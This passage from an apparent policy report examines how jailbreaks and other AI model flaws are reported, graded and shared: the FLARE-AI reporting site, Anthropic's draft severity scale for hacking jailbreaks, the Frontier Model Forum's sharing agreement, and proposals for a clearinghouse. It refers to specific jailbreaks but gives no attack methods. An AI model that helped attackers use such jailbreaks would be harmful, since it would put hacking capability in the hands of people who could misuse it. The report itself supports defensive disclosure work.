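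The 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. An employee's name on a paper doesn't commit the employer, and Google still keeps jailbreaks out of its reward programme. HackerOne itself publicly endorsed the proposal in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, which argued for standard flaw reports, safe harbor and a central hub. HackerOne would probably gain business if more companies opened flaw programmes.

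### FLARE-AI

Several of the same researchers then built a working version, a free and open-source website called FLARE-AI, and released it on 1 July 2026. Anyone can use it, anonymously if they wish, to report any flaw in any general-purpose AI system.

The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and leads to guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but the finder can fill in up to 30.

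The site then produces a report with separate fields that software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The finder can download the report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to the recipients they choose. This would save a lot of work, since filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations might take a finder a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

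One of the recipients is CERT/CC, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University. Its specialists review a report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, as the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. That could create a public record even of flaws that a company leaves out of its own CVE entries, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks.

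Most of this delivery system was unfinished at launch. Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and said only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. For the rest, the site listed suggested recipients, and finders had to send the reports themselves. Staff from seven signatories (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) advised on the design, but that doesn't mean their companies will accept the reports.

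Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports of flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so the site does not keep reports. They also acknowledge that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to the site.

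### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

FLARE-AI gives finders a form and a list of recipients. Anthropic is developing a scale for grading flaws, now in draft, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. All four companies signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. The other partners belong to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest hacking model for defensive work.

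The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Severity rises roughly exponentially, so a level 4 is several times as serious as a level 3. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have scored highly then, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

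A jailbreak's severity grade depends on both the date and the model. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, but only the strongest model can find vulnerabilities that other tools miss, the jailbreak could be serious at that company and score zero at the other two. A shared report would therefore need a separate, dated grade for each model. Two companies could grade the same jailbreak differently and both be right, but without a common scale, nobody could tell an honest difference from a company playing down its own problem.

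Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 through the unpaid HackerOne programme described earlier, but only Anthropic receives the report. The scale has no shared channel for submitting reports. Anthropic published hypothetical and historical worked examples with its draft.

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta and the four companies above, had also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The forum modelled it on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Much like Anthropic's draft, the system grades a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

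### What companies tell one another

The forum also runs the only one of these channels that large developers are known to use. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to break into a company's systems), and dangerous capabilities. The agreement concentrates on severe risks, especially weapons and advanced hacking, so a report of biased job scores would have no obvious place in it.

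Only member firms can take part in the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve filters or design tests.

A company that receives an outsider's report can still share it through the forum. OpenAI, for example, could tell Google DeepMind about a biology jailbreak even if a confidentiality agreement prevents the finder from doing so. But the finder cannot know whether this happened, and the jailbreak may also work on models from companies outside the forum. Three of the eight companies that "Inception" affected (xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek) are not members.

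The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used them to improve their models. They had also produced test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either research or attacks. The forum did not say how many jailbreaks had been shared or fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much companies use the channel.

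One publicly known use of the forum had little to do with outside reports. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through it to stop Chinese competitors from extracting results from their models. This suggests that companies can cooperate quickly when a problem threatens their business.

| | Who may submit | Flaws covered | Signatories involved | Published use |
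|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | All | Seven gave advice on the design | Trials of early versions; no count of reports |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Anyone, but only to Anthropic and about Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Worked examples |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member firms | Severe weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Members shared jailbreaks; no figures |

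### Proposals for a clearinghouse

None of the three would take an outsider's jailbreak, grade it, warn every affected company and set a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do all of this and pay the finder from a fund the companies pay into. It would tell the affected companies and governments at the same time, and later publish how often jailbreaks occurred in each model and how long they took to fix. Their example is CERT/CC, which has coordinated software repairs between competing companies since 1988.

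The proposed clearinghouse is narrower than the Disclosure Coordination Center because it concentrates on jailbreaks. It is also more ambitious because it would also grade reports, while the centre's main job was to route them and manage delays. Grading would be the hardest part for companies to accept. If the clearinghouse relied on their money, it would also need some protection against pressure to grade leniently.

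President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC and FLARE-AI to be able to connect to it. The clearinghouse might well accept reports of jailbreaks that help with hacking, but reports of biased or false answers would have to go elsewhere.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body sets rules for outside reports, the three largest programmes could quickly adopt the same ones, but the companies would be writing the rules for grading their own flaws.

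### What the pledges contributed

The reporting pledge doesn't appear to have caused any of these efforts directly. The severity scale has the clearest origin, the US Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026. The department imposed them after Anthropic did not immediately fix a jailbreak and disable access, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the episode had shown the need for a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and it started drafting the scale with its partners within weeks, nearly three years after the White House signing.

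FLARE-AI came out of academic work. Zhu and colleagues trace it to earlier research on legal protection for testers, trials with hundreds of people at the hacker conference DEF CON, and a series of workshops. Google and Microsoft staff helped with the 2025 paper, though the pledge did not require this.

The Frontier Model Forum seems more closely connected to the commitments. It started in July 2023, the month of the first White House signing, with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing information about risks. A separate White House commitment asked companies to join or establish a forum for that purpose. The commitments as a whole therefore probably helped produce the sharing agreement, although the promise to reward outsiders did not. The companies still took 20 months to sign the agreement, partly because lawyers had to work out what competitors could share without breaking antitrust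 law or giving away trade secrets.

The wording of the reporting pledge explains much of this. Each company promised to reward reports about its own systems, which it could do without coordinating with any other company. None of the three texts named a body to receive reports, even though CERT/CC had been doing similar work for 35 years. The governments did not ask for comparable results either, and the OECD's later questionnaire did not produce them.

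Companies also had reasons to prefer their own arrangements. Sharing a jailbreak reveals a weakness to competitors and may create a record that someone could use in court. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, warns that companies will share less if they fear lawsuits, penalties or a loss of competitive advantage. Grading in-house also lets a company decide how serious its own flaws are. The Fable 5 case made those grades more important, because a serious one might now lead a government to restrict a product. It also gave companies a reason to want a common scale, since without one a government may treat a minor jailbreak as a major one.

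### Whether a standard in 2023 would have come too early

Governments were arguably right not to set a standard in 2023. Few companies had experience paying for reports of model flaws, and nobody knew which kinds of flaw would matter most. A form designed for chatbots would have suited the agents of 2026 badly. OpenAI's public safety programme, for example, is now mostly about agents. The Frontier Model Forum still describes the field as "nascent" and warns that broad definitions can bury serious reports under trivial ones.

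Separate programmes also let companies try different rules. Anthropic and OpenAI tested jailbreaks against fixed sets of questions, and OpenAI required prompt injections to work at least half the time. Both ideas could go into a later standard. FLARE-AI's design drew on the differences among twelve existing systems, which would not have been possible if everyone had used the same form from the start.

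This argument is much stronger against a detailed severity scale than against a short form. For its draft, Anthropic needed a way to compare a jailbreak with what other models and tools could already do, and an equivalent scale from 2023 would have needed constant revision. A short form could have listed the system, the version, the date and the steps to reproduce a flaw, which were standard in software reports long before 2023. Governments could have recommended those items without predicting how AI would develop. They could also have asked companies to accept reports from CERT/CC, whose work on "Inception" required no new institution.

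Others can learn from a company's programme only if the company publishes what it learned. Anthropic has released some results from its jailbreak tests, but companies have said little about how many reports they reject, how long repairs take or which rules produce the best reports. A standard written now would therefore draw mostly on the programmes' published rules, with much less evidence about how well those rules worked.
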